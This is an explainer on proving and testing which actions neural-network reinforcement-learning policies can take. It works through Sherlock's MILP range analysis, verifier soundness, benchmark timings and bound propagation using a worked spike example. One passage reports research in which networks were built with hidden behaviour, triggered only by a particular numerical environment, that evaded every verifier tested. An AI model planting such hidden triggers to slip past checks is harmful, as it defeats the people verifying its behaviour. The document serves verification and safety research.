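# Formal verification and sampling-based testing of reinforcement-learning policies: what each can establish about the actions chosen

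## Policies, states and the questions asked about actions

A reinforcement-learning policy is the part of a trained controller that takes in numbers describing the current state, such as positions, speeds or sensor readings, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle, a motor torque or a choice between turning left and right. During reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Formal verification and sampling-based testing are two ways to find out which actions the trained network can take. Verification treats the network as a mathematical object and tries to prove statements about whole regions of states, while testing runs the network on particular states and examines the results.

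People want this kind of evidence because nobody wrote down the rule that the network follows. Training raises the average reward over the states encountered in training, and a network can do very well on average while still choosing odd actions in a few states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) says that such policies can become unsafe under rare conditions or when the input data shifts, among other circumstances.

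### What goes in and what comes out

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function that maps observations, meaning whatever the controller can know about its surroundings, to actions. Below, "state" means the input to the policy, including any memory the policy carries from one step to the next.

A continuous policy outputs the action itself, as one number, such as a torque, or as several numbers if there are several motors. A discrete policy chooses from a small set of actions. Its network outputs a score for each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. The scores usually change without jumps as the state changes, but the chosen action switches abruptly when a different action's score becomes the highest. A random policy outputs probabilities, and the controller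 draws the action from them, so the same state can lead to different actions. The controller can instead always take the most probable action, as it does in the agents that Mazouni and colleagues describe, which makes their policies discrete.

Trying a policy, the obvious way to learn what it does, shows its actions only in the cases tried. Dijkstra (1970), in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, explained why this is not enough for ordinary software. Running every case would take millions of years even for a simple program, and random trials cover a negligible fraction of the cases, so they miss whole classes of critical ones. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

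The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, which can be proved correct by running every input. Strictly speaking, this covers every policy on a digital computer. There are about 1.07 billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1, and a tester could run a policy with one input on each of them. With five such inputs, there are around 10⁴⁵ combinations, which is too many to test.

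How much the action can differ between a tested state and a nearby untested one depends on how steep the network is, and a tester who sees only inputs and outputs does not know this. A tester or verifier with white-box access has the weights and the architecture, while one with black-box access can only submit states and read off actions. Dijkstra observed that a program can only be tested as long as its mechanism is a black box, and that a stronger conclusion has to come from its internal structure. The same is true of networks, so Sherlock, a tool that bounds the output of a ReLU network, needs the weights, while random sampling and Bayesian optimisation do not.

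### An example policy

A network small enough to solve by hand helps to keep the different kinds of evidence apart. It has one input x between 0 and 1 and one output u:

u(x) = 0.2x + ReLU(1000(x − 0.700)) − 2·ReLU(1000(x − 0.701)) + ReLU(1000(x − 0.702))

Here ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), a common activation function that makes the network piecewise linear. Since x is never negative, 0.2x equals 0.2·ReLU(x), so the formula describes an ordinary network with one hidden layer of four units. In this example, u is a motor command and 1 is the largest command the motor tolerates.

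Up to x = 0.700, all three steep terms are zero and u = 0.2x. Then the first term switches on and u rises with a slope of about 1000, reaching 0.1402 + 1 = 1.1402 at x = 0.701. There the term with the factor −2 switches on, and u falls about as steeply. At x = 0.702 the last term switches on and cancels the steep slope, so u is again 0.2x, reaching 0.2 at x = 1. The graph is a gentle ramp with one spike, 0.002 wide at its base.

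The command exceeds the limit only near the tip of the spike. On the rising side, 0.2x + 1000(x − 0.700) = 1 gives x = 701/1000.2, or about 0.70086. On the falling side, 0.2x + 1000(0.702 − x) = 1 gives x = 701/999.8, or about 0.70114. The states between these two points make up 0.028% of all states, or roughly one in 3,570. The spike raises the average command over [0, 1] only from 0.1 to 0.101, so any measure that depends on averages barely changes.

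In a discrete version, a command u(x) above 1 means action B, and any other command means action A. Equivalently, B scores u(x), A always scores 1, and the policy chooses the higher-scoring action, or A if they tie.

This network's weights are hand-picked rather than trained, so that school algebra gives the right answers. By contrast, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the organisers of this yearly contest between verification tools generally do not know the true answer to a contest problem in advance.

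### Four questions about a state set

A question about actions can be answered only once the set of states it covers, X, is fixed. X is usually a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit, or a polyhedron, which is defined by several linear inequalities. It can be the whole operating range, but Marzari and colleagues describe a smaller set as typical, a neighbourhood of one nominal state that is wide enough to cover sensor noise or errors in estimating the state. For the example policy, X is the interval [0, 1].

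The simplest question is whether an action can occur at all. Marzari and colleagues define a set Y of unsafe outputs and say that the policy f violates the property if f(x) is in Y for some state x in X, so one such state is enough to prove a violation.

Asking whether the action always stays within limits is equivalent to asking whether it can go outside them, because "always within limits" is true exactly when "can go outside" is false. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write the "always" version as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Their Y holds the permitted outputs, while Marzari and colleagues use the same letter for the forbidden ones, so it is easy to misread either paper. A single state where the action goes outside the limits refutes "always", but no single state can establish it.

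With a continuous action, both questions are optimisation problems. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) formulates many of these problems as minimising a function of the network's output over the given input set. Minimising u and then −u gives the action range, the interval from the smallest to the largest action over X. If the policy is continuous and X is a box, every value in that interval occurs somewhere in X.

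Asking how often an action occurs is different, because it requires a probability distribution over the states as well as X. The answer is a number between 0 and 1, called the violation rate if the action is forbidden. For a random policy, the rate averages over both the state and the random draw of the action. Asking whether an action can occur is also much less informative for a random policy, because many random policy networks give every action a probability above zero in every state. People then ask whether that probability can exceed some threshold.

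Finally, one can ask where the action occurs. Marzari and colleagues define the answer as the set of all x in X with f(x) in Y, also known as the preimage of Y. The other answers follow from this set, since the action occurs somewhere in X if the set is not empty, and the rate is the set's share of the distribution. Marzari and colleagues classify finding one violating state as NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Enumerating all of them exactly is #P-hard, the corresponding label for counting problems, which are generally harder.

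| Question | In symbols | True answer for the example policy |
|---|---|---|
| Can the command exceed 1? | some x in X has u(x) > 1 | Yes, for instance at x = 0.701 |
| Does it always stay within 1? | every x in X has u(x) ≤ 1 | No. The action range is [0, 1.1402] |
| How often does it exceed 1? | P(u(x) > 1), x uniform on X | 0.00028 |
| Where does it exceed 1? | {x in X : u(x) > 1} | Between about 0.70086 and 0.70114 |

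Researchers who test whole systems in simulation make similar distinctions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, separates falsification, which looks for any disturbance that makes the system fail, from estimating the probability of failure. It also lists finding the most likely failure, which requires both the failing cases and a distribution over them.

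### "Never", "rarely" and "not seen"

In a safety report, "never", "rarely" and "have not seen" express different kinds of claims, although they can look like degrees of the same reassurance. "The policy never commands more than 1" is a claim about every state in X, and it is false for the example policy. "The policy rarely commands more than 1" is a claim about a distribution of states. It is true if x is uniform on [0, 1], but the rate is 14% if x is uniform between 0.700 and 0.702, and zero if x never exceeds 0.5. "We have not seen the policy command more than 1" is a claim about a list of states that somebody tried, and readers can learn very little from it without that list.

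If the policy never takes an action in X, that action has a rate of zero under any distribution on X, and no test within X will find it. But a rate of zero under one distribution does not prove that the policy never takes the action. The example policy outputs exactly 0.5 at two states, near 0.70036 and 0.70164. Because two points have zero length, the probability of that command is zero under the uniform distribution, even though the policy does output it at those states.

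A small violation rate can also mean frequent violations. A controller that acts ten times a second would exceed the limit about once every six minutes if its states came up uniformly and independently, though states in a real control loop are not independent. Mazouni and colleagues consider a violation rate more informative than a verdict of safe or unsafe, and it surely is for comparing two flawed policies. But the verdict is still needed if even one violation is too many.

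Dijkstra's complaint that random trials cover a negligible fraction of the cases needs narrowing for the same reason. Such trials cannot establish that a policy never takes a given action, but they can estimate how often it does. A poll of a thousand voters also covers a negligible fraction of the electorate, yet it gives a usable estimate, with confidence bounds that show how precise it is.

### Soundness, completeness and the tester's version of them

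A verifier takes a policy, a state set X and a property, and returns one of three verdicts, which Liu and colleagues label "holds", "violated" and "unknown". The verifier is sound if it returns "holds" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or returns a counterexample, a concrete state in X where the policy violates the property.

Many verifiers are sound but incomplete, usually because they over-approximate, computing a set that is larger than the exact set of possible actions but certain to contain it. If such a tool encloses the actions of the example policy in [0, 1.3], it proves u ≤ 1.5. It leaves u ≤ 1.2 undecided, although that bound is true, because the result doesn't show whether the policy can choose actions between 1.2 and 1.3 or whether the over-approximation added them. Liu and colleagues, who class Sherlock as sound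 but incomplete, warn that a solver that over-approximates may return "violated" for a property that holds. A "violated" result from an incomplete verifier is therefore weak evidence unless it comes with a state at which the property fails.

Every violation that a tester reports is real, since anyone can run the policy on the reported state and check. When a tester reports nothing, the property may hold or the search may have missed a violation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, draw a consequence from the common definition of completeness, under which a method is complete if it answers "true" for every property that is true. A search that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete by this definition, because a true property has no counterexamples to find. It is not sound, because it also answers "true" when it misses a counterexample,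 so an empty search should not be treated as proof that the property holds.

The contest rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that breaks the property when they run the network on it. A tool gains 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. One entrant, SobolBox, is a black-box tool that spreads sample points evenly over the state set and then refines the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "unsat" verdict as "high-confidence but unsound". In the contest, "unsat" means that no counterexample exists, whereas Mazouni and colleagues use UNSAT for a policy that fails.

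A verifier based on a theoretically sound method can still have an unsound implementation. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of test problems with planted counterexamples that are hard for ordinary attacks to find. It exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It also describes a case from the 2023 contest in which Marabou claimed to have verified every problem in one benchmark, but the result later proved unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

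The function a verifier analyses can also differ from the one the machine computes. Szász and colleagues note that verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds, so the order and precision of its operations can change the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In the example policy, 0.7 has no exact binary form, so rounding would move the edges of the spike very slightly. But Szász and colleagues also built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular numerical environment triggers, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Testing avoids this mismatch when the tester runs the deployed implementation in its own environment rather than a copy on another machine.

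## Computing the range of a policy's actions with Sherlock

School algebra was enough to find the action range of the example policy, but a network with hundreds of units requires a computer search, which Sherlock performs. Dutta, Jha and colleagues published Sherlock's method in 2018 in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*. They wanted to catch dangerous outputs before a controller is used, such as a command that locks a robot arm or pushes a car's throttle past its rated limit.

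They call the task range estimation. The user supplies a ReLU network F with one output, a polyhedron P of states, written as Ax ≤ b, and a tolerance δ greater than zero. P has to be compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its own edges, so that F reaches a largest and a smallest value somewhere in P. Sherlock returns an interval [ℓ, u] with two properties:

- ℓ ≤ F(x) ≤ u for every state x in P
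- u ≤ max F + δ and ℓ ≥ min F − δ, with both extremes taken over P

The first property alone is easy to satisfy, since an interval from minus a billion to a billion contains the actions of nearly any controller. The second property lets the interval extend past the true range of actions by at most δ at each end. Finding ℓ is the same problem as finding u with the signs reversed, so explaining u is enough.

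If the policy has several outputs, Sherlock can bound them one at a time, which gives a box that contains every action the policy can choose. *Sherlock*, a later paper on the tool by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, also bounds linear combinations of outputs. Suppose a policy can run either of two motors at full power, but never both at once. The box includes both motors at full power, but a bound on the sum of the two commands can exclude that combination.

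### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

Sherlock relies on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, and a variable t that can only be 0 or 1 can record which piece applies. If a is the weighted sum entering the unit and z is its output, four inequalities describe the unit:

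- z ≥ a
- z ≤ a + M·t
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ M·(1 − t)

M is a large constant. When t = 0, the first two inequalities force z = a, and the third then requires a to be at least zero, so the unit is on. When t = 1, the last two force z = 0, and the first then requires a to be at most zero, so the unit is off. In both cases M makes the remaining inequality too loose to have any effect. The encoding is exact, so it adds no actions that the network can't take.

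M must be at least as large as the absolute value of any sum a entering a unit, or the encoding can rule out real states. Dutta and colleagues write that M must exceed the largest possible output of any unit, and *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020), which also analyses neural controllers with MILPs, gives the same condition. Taken literally, this condition is too weak. In the example policy, the largest output of any hidden unit is 300, at x = 1, but the sum entering the last unit is −702 at x = 0. When a unit is off, the second inequality becomes 0 ≤ a + M, so M = 301 would exclude every state below x = 0.401, and a solver would report a smallest command of 0.0802 instead of 0. The estimate that Dutta and colleagues use in practice avoids this problem because it comes from norms of the weight matrices, which limit the sums on both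 sides of zero.

The MILP for a whole network contains these four inequalities for every ReLU, the inequalities that define P, and an equation for the output y. Dutta and colleagues prove that maximising y under these constraints gives exactly the largest action over P.

### Branch-and-cut

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, but there may be too many patterns to check one by one. Solving mixed-integer linear programs is NP-hard, although the usual method, branch-and-cut, can often discard large groups of patterns at once.

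The solver starts by letting every t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program called the relaxation. Since the relaxation allows every solution of the real problem, its maximum can't be lower than the true one. If every t comes out as 0 or 1, the solution is valid for the real problem. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional t and splits the problem in two, with t = 0 on one branch and t = 1 on the other. It discards a branch if no state satisfies the branch's constraints, or if the branch's relaxed maximum is no higher than the value of the best valid solution found so far.

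The example policy is small enough to work through by hand. Here M = 702, and the 0.2x term needs no binary variable because x is never negative. Only the three steep units need one, and they switch on at 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702.

| Units fixed so far | Relaxed maximum | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 702.14 | Split on the 0.700 unit |
| 0.700 on | 351.64 | Split on the 0.702 unit |
| 0.700 on, 0.702 off | 1.1402 | Genuine solution at x = 0.701 |
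| 0.700 on, 0.702 on | 0.2 | Discard, below 1.1402 |
| 0.700 off | 350.14 | Split on the 0.702 unit |
| 0.700 off, 0.702 off | 0.14 | Discard, below 1.1402 |
| 0.700 off, 0.702 on | No such state | Discard |

The relaxed maximum in the first row is 702.14, although the policy never exceeds 1.1402. It occurs at x = 0.701, where the 0.700 unit should output 1 and the 0.702 unit should output 0, but the inequalities allow outputs of 351.5 and 350.5 when t is near one half. The first relaxed maximum for this policy is always M + 0.1402, so an M of a million would give a bound of about a million. In a large network, loose bounds like this keep the solver from discarding branches early.

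The "cut" in the name is an inequality that the solver adds to tighten the relaxation without splitting. It holds for every genuine solution but not for the current fractional one. For the 0.700 unit, a lies between −700 and 300, and the straight line from output 0 at a = −700 to output 300 at a = 300 lies on or above the ReLU throughout that range. Adding z ≤ 0.3(a + 700) therefore removes no real state, and at x = 0.701 it lowers the unit's largest permitted output from 351.5 to 210.3.

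A solver can discard more branches when it has a better genuine solution. If the best one in the example had been 0.1, the solver could not have discarded the 0.14 branch or the 0.2 branch immediately. Dutta and colleagues therefore first look for high values with a method that takes less computation.

### Climbing between solver calls

A general MILP solver makes no use of the fact that a network's output changes continuously with the state and has a slope almost everywhere. Sherlock does use it, in a loop:

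1. Draw a random state in P and run the policy on it.
2. Climb from that state to a nearby one with a higher output. Call the output reached û.
3. Have the MILP solver look for any state in P where the output is at least û + δ. The solver stops at the first one it finds.
4. If there is such a state, go back to step 2 and climb from there. If the solver proves that there is none, return u = û + δ.

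Step 2 could climb by ordinary gradient ascent, which follows the slope a short distance at a time, but ReLU networks allow longer steps. At any given state, some units are on and the rest are off. With the pattern fixed in the earlier layers, the sum entering each unit is a linear function of the state, so requiring it to be positive or negative is a linear inequality. The states that share a pattern therefore form a polyhedron. The policy has a constant slope throughout this region, so a linear program can find the highest point that lies in both the region and P, and the search can move there in one step.

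That point is usually on the region's boundary. Sherlock shifts it slightly at random, so it can land in a neighbouring region with a different slope, and solves another linear program there. It stops climbing when the gain or the step becomes too small, or after a preset number of steps.

The loop must end, because every success in step 3 raises the output by at least δ, and the output can't exceed its true maximum over P. If the first random state gives output u₀ and the true maximum is u*, there are at most (u* − u₀)/δ successes. In practice there are often far fewer. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, used δ = 0.001 on random networks with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten units. Sherlock needed 24 iterations on average and at most 104.

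The guarantee on u follows from the last round. The solver has proved that no state reaches û + δ, so u* is below u. And û is the policy's output at an actual state, so û can't exceed u*, which means that u = û + δ can't exceed u* + δ. Together,

u* ≤ u ≤ u* + δ.

The argument holds even if the climbing works poorly, as long as it doesn't lower the output. Poor climbing only leads to more solver calls. But the bound would be false if the solver wrongly returned "no such state" or if M were too small.

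### A run on the example policy

Suppose that δ = 0.05 and the first random state is x = 0.9, where the command is 0.18. All three steep units are on for every state from 0.702 to 1. The slope in this region is 0.2, so the linear program moves to x = 1, where the command is 0.2. The search cannot climb any further from there, so climbing alone would report 0.2 as the maximum.

The solver now has to find a state where the command is at least 0.25. This rules out the branches in the table above with maxima of 0.14 and 0.2, leaving only the spike, where the 0.700 unit is on and the 0.702 unit is off. Any state between about 0.70011 and 0.70189 meets this requirement. At x = 0.7005, for example, the command is 0.6401. The slope from there is about 1000, and one linear program reaches the tip of the spike at x = 0.701, where the command is 1.1402.

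In the next call, the solver looks for a state in which the command is at least 1.1902. The relaxed maximum on the last remaining branch is 1.1402, so the solver has proved that no such state exists, and Sherlock returns 1.1902.

Sherlock finds the lower bound the same way. From x = 0.9, the linear program descends to x = 0.702, where the command is 0.1404, and stops because the command rises again inside the spike. The solver then finds a state with a command of at most 0.0904. The next descent reaches a command of 0 at x = 0, and the solver shows that no state has a command of −0.05 or less. Sherlock returns the range [−0.05, 1.1902], while the true range is [0, 1.1402].

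The solver found the spike by eliminating the other on-off patterns, so it did not matter that the spike covers only 0.2% of the states. The starting state was also unlucky. From any state below 0.700, the first linear program stops at x = 0.700, and a slight shift to the right puts the search on the steep side of the spike. Climbing can then reach the tip without the solver, although only the solver can prove that nothing higher exists.

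A policy that commanded 1.1402 over half of its states could produce the same upper bound.

### What the tolerance costs

To decide whether a policy stays within a limit, the user compares the limit with both û and u. If u is below the limit, the policy stays within it everywhere in P. If û is above the limit, the policy exceeds it, and the state that produced û is a counterexample. If the limit lies between û and u, the result is inconclusive, and Liu and colleagues' version of Sherlock returns "unknown". In the run above, a limit of 1 gives "violated", with x = 0.701 as the counterexample, while a limit of 1.15 gives "unknown".

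Suppose that another policy has a true maximum of 0.98, its motor tolerates up to 1, and δ is 0.05. If the climbing reaches the true maximum, the solver rules out 1.03, and Sherlock returns that as its bound. The policy is within its limit, but this bound can't certify it. A less successful climb could have given a more useful bound. If it had stalled at 0.94, the solver would have ruled out 0.99, which would have proved that the policy stays within its limit.

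Any tolerance δ below 0.02 is certain to settle this case, and with δ = 0.01 the bound is at most 0.99. A smaller tolerance takes more solver time because the loop may need more rounds and the final proof is harder. The threshold in that proof lies closer to outputs the policy produces, so the solver can discard fewer branches.

Checking a single limit takes less computation than finding the whole range because, as Liu and colleagues point out, one solver call can check it directly. For the policy with a maximum of 0.98, the solver would search for a state with a command of 1 or more, find none, and certify the limit without any δ. Sherlock's loop makes more sense when the user wants to know the range itself, for instance to choose a motor or to see how much margin is left.

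The 2017 version reports such a range for a neural controller with three inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 200 units. The controller had learned to imitate model predictive control, a method that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. With each state variable between −0.5 and 0.5, Sherlock bounded the controller's output within [−2.68772, 3.00263]. Because δ was 0.001, the true maximum is at least 3.00163. If the actuator's limit were 3, these figures would prove that the controller exceeds it for some state in that range.

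### The 2018 benchmarks

Dutta and colleagues tried Sherlock on 16 networks in 2018, with δ = 0.05 throughout. They compared it with what they call a monolithic MILP, in which the commercial solver Gurobi gets the whole maximisation at once and there is no separate climbing. They also compared it with the tool that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, had built by extending the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLUs. These are CPU times on one core for nine of the networks:

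| Neurons | Layers | Sherlock | Plain MILP | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 9 s |
| 731 | 7 | 3.9 s | 3.1 s | 1 h 35 min |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 min 20 s | 36 s | 1 h 6 min |
| 1,527 | 9 | 56 s | 2 min 11 s | Did not finish |
| 2,292 | 14 | 8 min 11 s | 1 h 1 min | Did not finish |
| 2,340 | 26 | 17 min 12 s | 18 min 58 s | Did not finish |
| 3,057 | 19 | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min | Did not finish |
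| 3,822 | 24 | 5 h 57 min | Timed out | Did not finish |
| 6,845 | 127 | 3 min 27 s | Timed out | Did not finish |

Sherlock was faster than the plain MILP on all six networks with more than 1,000 neurons. The plain MILP was faster on eight of the other ten, usually by a few seconds or less. Climbing reduces the total time only if it saves the solver more time than it takes, and on a small network there is little to save.

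Reluplex finished 6 of the 16 and stopped with an internal error on the other 10. It had the easier task, because Dutta and colleagues used it only to check the range Sherlock had already computed. But they used an early prototype, and its crashes are weak evidence about the underlying approach. Reluplex also has successors, so the comparison is best read as a record of what these tools could do in 2018.

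CPU time is the total across all cores, so it can be much longer than the elapsed time. With 23 cores, Sherlock used 72 hours and 39 minutes of CPU time on the 3,822-neuron network, which is a little over three hours of elapsed time if every core was busy throughout. The plain MILP used 111 hours and 35 minutes of CPU time. Sherlock needed about twelve times as much CPU time on 23 cores as on one, and Dutta and colleagues suggest that this is because parallel threads explore more branches than necessary.

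### Why the largest network was one of the easiest

The 6,845-neuron network took less than four minutes, while one with 3,822 neurons took hours, partly because of luck. On the largest network, the climb from the first random state reached the global maximum, and the first relaxation was tight enough to prove that no value was higher by δ. The solver explored only one node of its search tree, compared with about 30,000 on one core and 84,000 on 23 cores for the 3,822-neuron network.

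Among networks of the same kind, running time does increase with size. The networks with 1,527, 2,292, 3,057 and 3,822 neurons grow by 765 neurons and five layers at a time, which suggests that they are the same control loop repeated for more time steps. Each increase multiplied Sherlock's single-core time by five to nine.

The solver has to work through every on-off pattern that it can't discard, and the number of neurons is a poor guide to how many there are. A unit that stays on, or stays off, over all of P adds no patterns. If P for the example policy were [0, 0.5] instead of [0, 1], all three steep units would be off throughout, and one linear program would solve the problem. The same network can therefore be easy to analyze over a small box around one state and very hard over the whole operating range.

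Whether Sherlock can solve a network also depends on how densely its units are connected. In the 2017 version, Dutta and colleagues generated random networks with ten inputs and 250 neurons in five hidden layers, and varied only the share of non-zero weights. Given 20 minutes per network, Sherlock solved 99 out of 100 when 5% of the weights were non-zero, 8 when 20% were, and none when 50% were. Among random networks with only 80 neurons, in eight hidden layers of ten, it solved all 100 when 20% of the weights were non-zero but only 40 when 95% were.

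A user can't tell from a policy's size how long a proof will take. A trial run on the actual network and state set will be more informative than any published table. If the run times out, splitting the state set into smaller boxes may help, since fewer units switch within each box.

### Which policies Sherlock can handle

None of the 16 benchmark networks was a reinforcement-learning policy. Five were small two-input networks that Dutta and colleagues had fitted to known formulas, chosen to have different numbers of local minima. (Their text counts four such functions and 12 other networks, but labels five networks as fitted.) The rest were unwound control loops, in which copies of a controller network alternate with copies of a network that imitates the physical system. Such a chain outputs a state several steps later rather than an action. Dutta and colleagues mention controllers learned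 by reinforcement learning only as a possible application.

The guarantee also holds for such controllers, because the encoding uses only the weights, however they were trained. The running times can't be assumed to carry over, because training affects which units switch and how tight the relaxations are, and these benchmarks contain no evidence of how reinforcement learning affects either.

The activation function is a firmer restriction, because the 2018 implementation supports only ReLU networks. The paper does explain how to encode smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, by dividing the curve into pieces, replacing each piece with a straight line plus an error margin, and adding a binary variable for each piece. The resulting interval would still contain every action, but the error margins would widen it, and δ would no longer limit the total excess. If a ReLU policy uses tanh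 only at the end, to keep the action within bounds, the user can avoid this encoding by computing the range without tanh and then applying tanh to both ends. This works because tanh is always increasing.

Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Demo Abstract*, connected Sherlock to models of the controlled system by combining it with another tool, but they still worked with ReLU networks. The code remains public on the lead author's GitHub account, souradeep-111, which also has a separate repository named sherlock_2. The account's front page doesn't show when either last changed, so it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the tool. Sherlock is missing from the table of verification tools that Marzari and colleagues published in 2026. They found that as the number of properties to check grows, exact solvers fall behind bound propagation, which encloses a network's outputs layer by layer.

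People still use the underlying method for small control networks. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a network with three hidden layers of eight units, trained to imitate a model predictive controller. MILPs solved to global optimality gave upper bounds on the size of the network's control input and on its deviation from the original controller. The bounds hold over a polyhedron somewhat larger than the set of states in which the controller is meant to operate. The original controller is at its input limit on 72% of that set, so even a small overshoot by the network could exceed the limit, but the MILP bound rules out any such violation.

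## Proofs about discrete and random action choices

Sherlock returns a range for each output of a network, which is enough if the output is a torque or a steering angle. A discrete policy outputs a score for each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. The ranges of these scores do not always show which action the controller will take.

Suppose a policy has one input x between 0 and 1 and chooses whichever of two actions has the higher score, where the scores are y₁ = x and y₂ = x + 0.1. It always chooses action 2, which scores 0.1 more than action 1 for every x. The ranges of the scores, [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1], are not enough to prove this. They allow y₁ to be 1 while y₂ is 0.1, but those two values never occur in the same state.

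A verifier can prove this by bounding the difference y₂ − y₁ instead of the two scores. Subtraction is linear, so one extra layer at the end of the network can compute the difference, as in Szász and colleagues' setup. Any tool that bounds a network's output, including Sherlock, can then bound the difference.

### "Always chosen" and "never chosen"

A policy always chooses action a in a state set X if a's score, y_a, is higher than every other action's score at every state in X. Everett turns this into one minimisation for each other action. With five actions, the verifier computes the smallest value of y_a − y_b over X for each of the four other actions b, and the claim holds if all four values are above zero.

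"Never chosen" is harder to split into comparisons with single rivals, because different rivals can beat a in different states. Take three actions with scores 0.4, x and 1 − x, again with x between 0 and 1. The policy never chooses the action that scores 0.4, because one of the others always scores at least 0.5. But neither of them beats it everywhere, since x falls below 0.4 near 0 and 1 − x falls below 0.4 near 1. Two proofs over smaller sets are enough. On [0, 0.5], 1 − x beats 0.4 by at least 0.1, and on [0.5, 1], x does.

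Many verifiers can also handle all the rival actions in one query. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of such queries. The user supplies an input property P and an output property Q, which normally describes the unwanted behaviour, and the verifier looks for a state that satisfies both. It returns SAT and such a state if one exists, or UNSAT if none does.

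| Claim about X | State the verifier looks for |
|---|---|
| The policy always chooses a | One with y_b ≥ y_a, in a separate query for each rival b |
| The policy never chooses a | One with y_a ≥ y_b for all rivals b at once |

The queries use ≥ because linear programs cannot express strict inequalities, so a tie counts as a violation. An UNSAT result therefore means the claim holds however the controller breaks ties, but the state returned with a SAT result may be a tie that the controller resolves harmlessly. In the discrete version of the example policy, action B scores u(x), A scores 1, and ties go to A. The scores first tie at x = 701/1000.2. The policy never chooses B up to and including that state, but a query for u(x) ≥ 1 over the same range returns that state as a counterexample. Running the deployed policy on the returned state shows which action it takes.

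Some policies instead take the action with the lowest score. One example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Kaulen and colleagues describe it among the contest's benchmarks. For these networks, every inequality in the table must be reversed.

Proving that a policy never takes a certain action can also reveal a problem, for example when a video-streaming policy never picks one of its available bitrates.

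### Searching for a violating state

Reluplex and its successor Marabou belong to a family of verifiers that treat a query as a satisfiability problem, a search for values that meet a list of constraints. Both represent the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values may at first violate the ReLU function. The solver finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then tries to correct these violations. If the corrections don't settle a unit, the solver splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off. The binary variables in Sherlock's MILP record the same on-off cases.

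Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate the splitting on a network with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The network outputs −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the query is whether this can be −0.5 or lower. Suppose the solver first splits on the ReLU(2x₁) unit. If that unit is off, x₁ is at most 0, so x₁ − x₂ is also at most 0 and both units output 0. The network then outputs 0, which is too high, so the solver can discard this case. In the other case, it soon finds a solution, such as x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.7, where the output is −0.6.

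If the solver first splits on the x₁ − x₂ unit, it cannot discard either case, because both contain solutions. When the x₁ − x₂ unit is on, x₁ is at least x₂ and therefore at least 0, so the 2x₁ unit is on too. Swisa and Katz's statement that neither case determines the state of the 2x₁ unit is therefore not quite right.

The order of splits makes little difference here, but in a large network a poor order can make the solver examine far more on-off patterns. Swisa and Katz trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the next split in Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu. Compared with Marabou's built-in rules, the agent reduced the average time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the setting. A bad choice by the agent slows the solver but doesn't weaken the proof or change the answer, because the solver still has to close every case.

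### Enclosing the outputs with bound propagation

The other family pushes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. The result is an over-approximation R of the policy's outputs over X. Comparing R with the set of forbidden outputs has three possible outcomes:

- R lies entirely outside the forbidden set, which proves that the policy never produces a forbidden output in X.
- R lies entirely inside the forbidden set, so every state in X is a violation.
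- R lies partly inside and partly outside, which leaves the question undecided.

Marzari and colleagues define reachability-based verification to return "violate" exactly when R lies entirely inside the forbidden set. The absence of that answer does not mean "safe", because it also covers the undecided case.

The simplest version propagates intervals. For the example policy with x in [0, 1], the 0.2x term lies in [0, 0.2], and the outputs of the 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702 units lie in [0, 300], [0, 299] and [0, 298]. The 0.701 unit's output is multiplied by −2 in the sum, so the lower bound on the command is 0 − 2 × 299 = −598 and the upper bound is 0.2 + 300 + 298 = 598.2. The true range is [0, 1.1402], so these bounds are correct but too wide to show whether the command can exceed 1.

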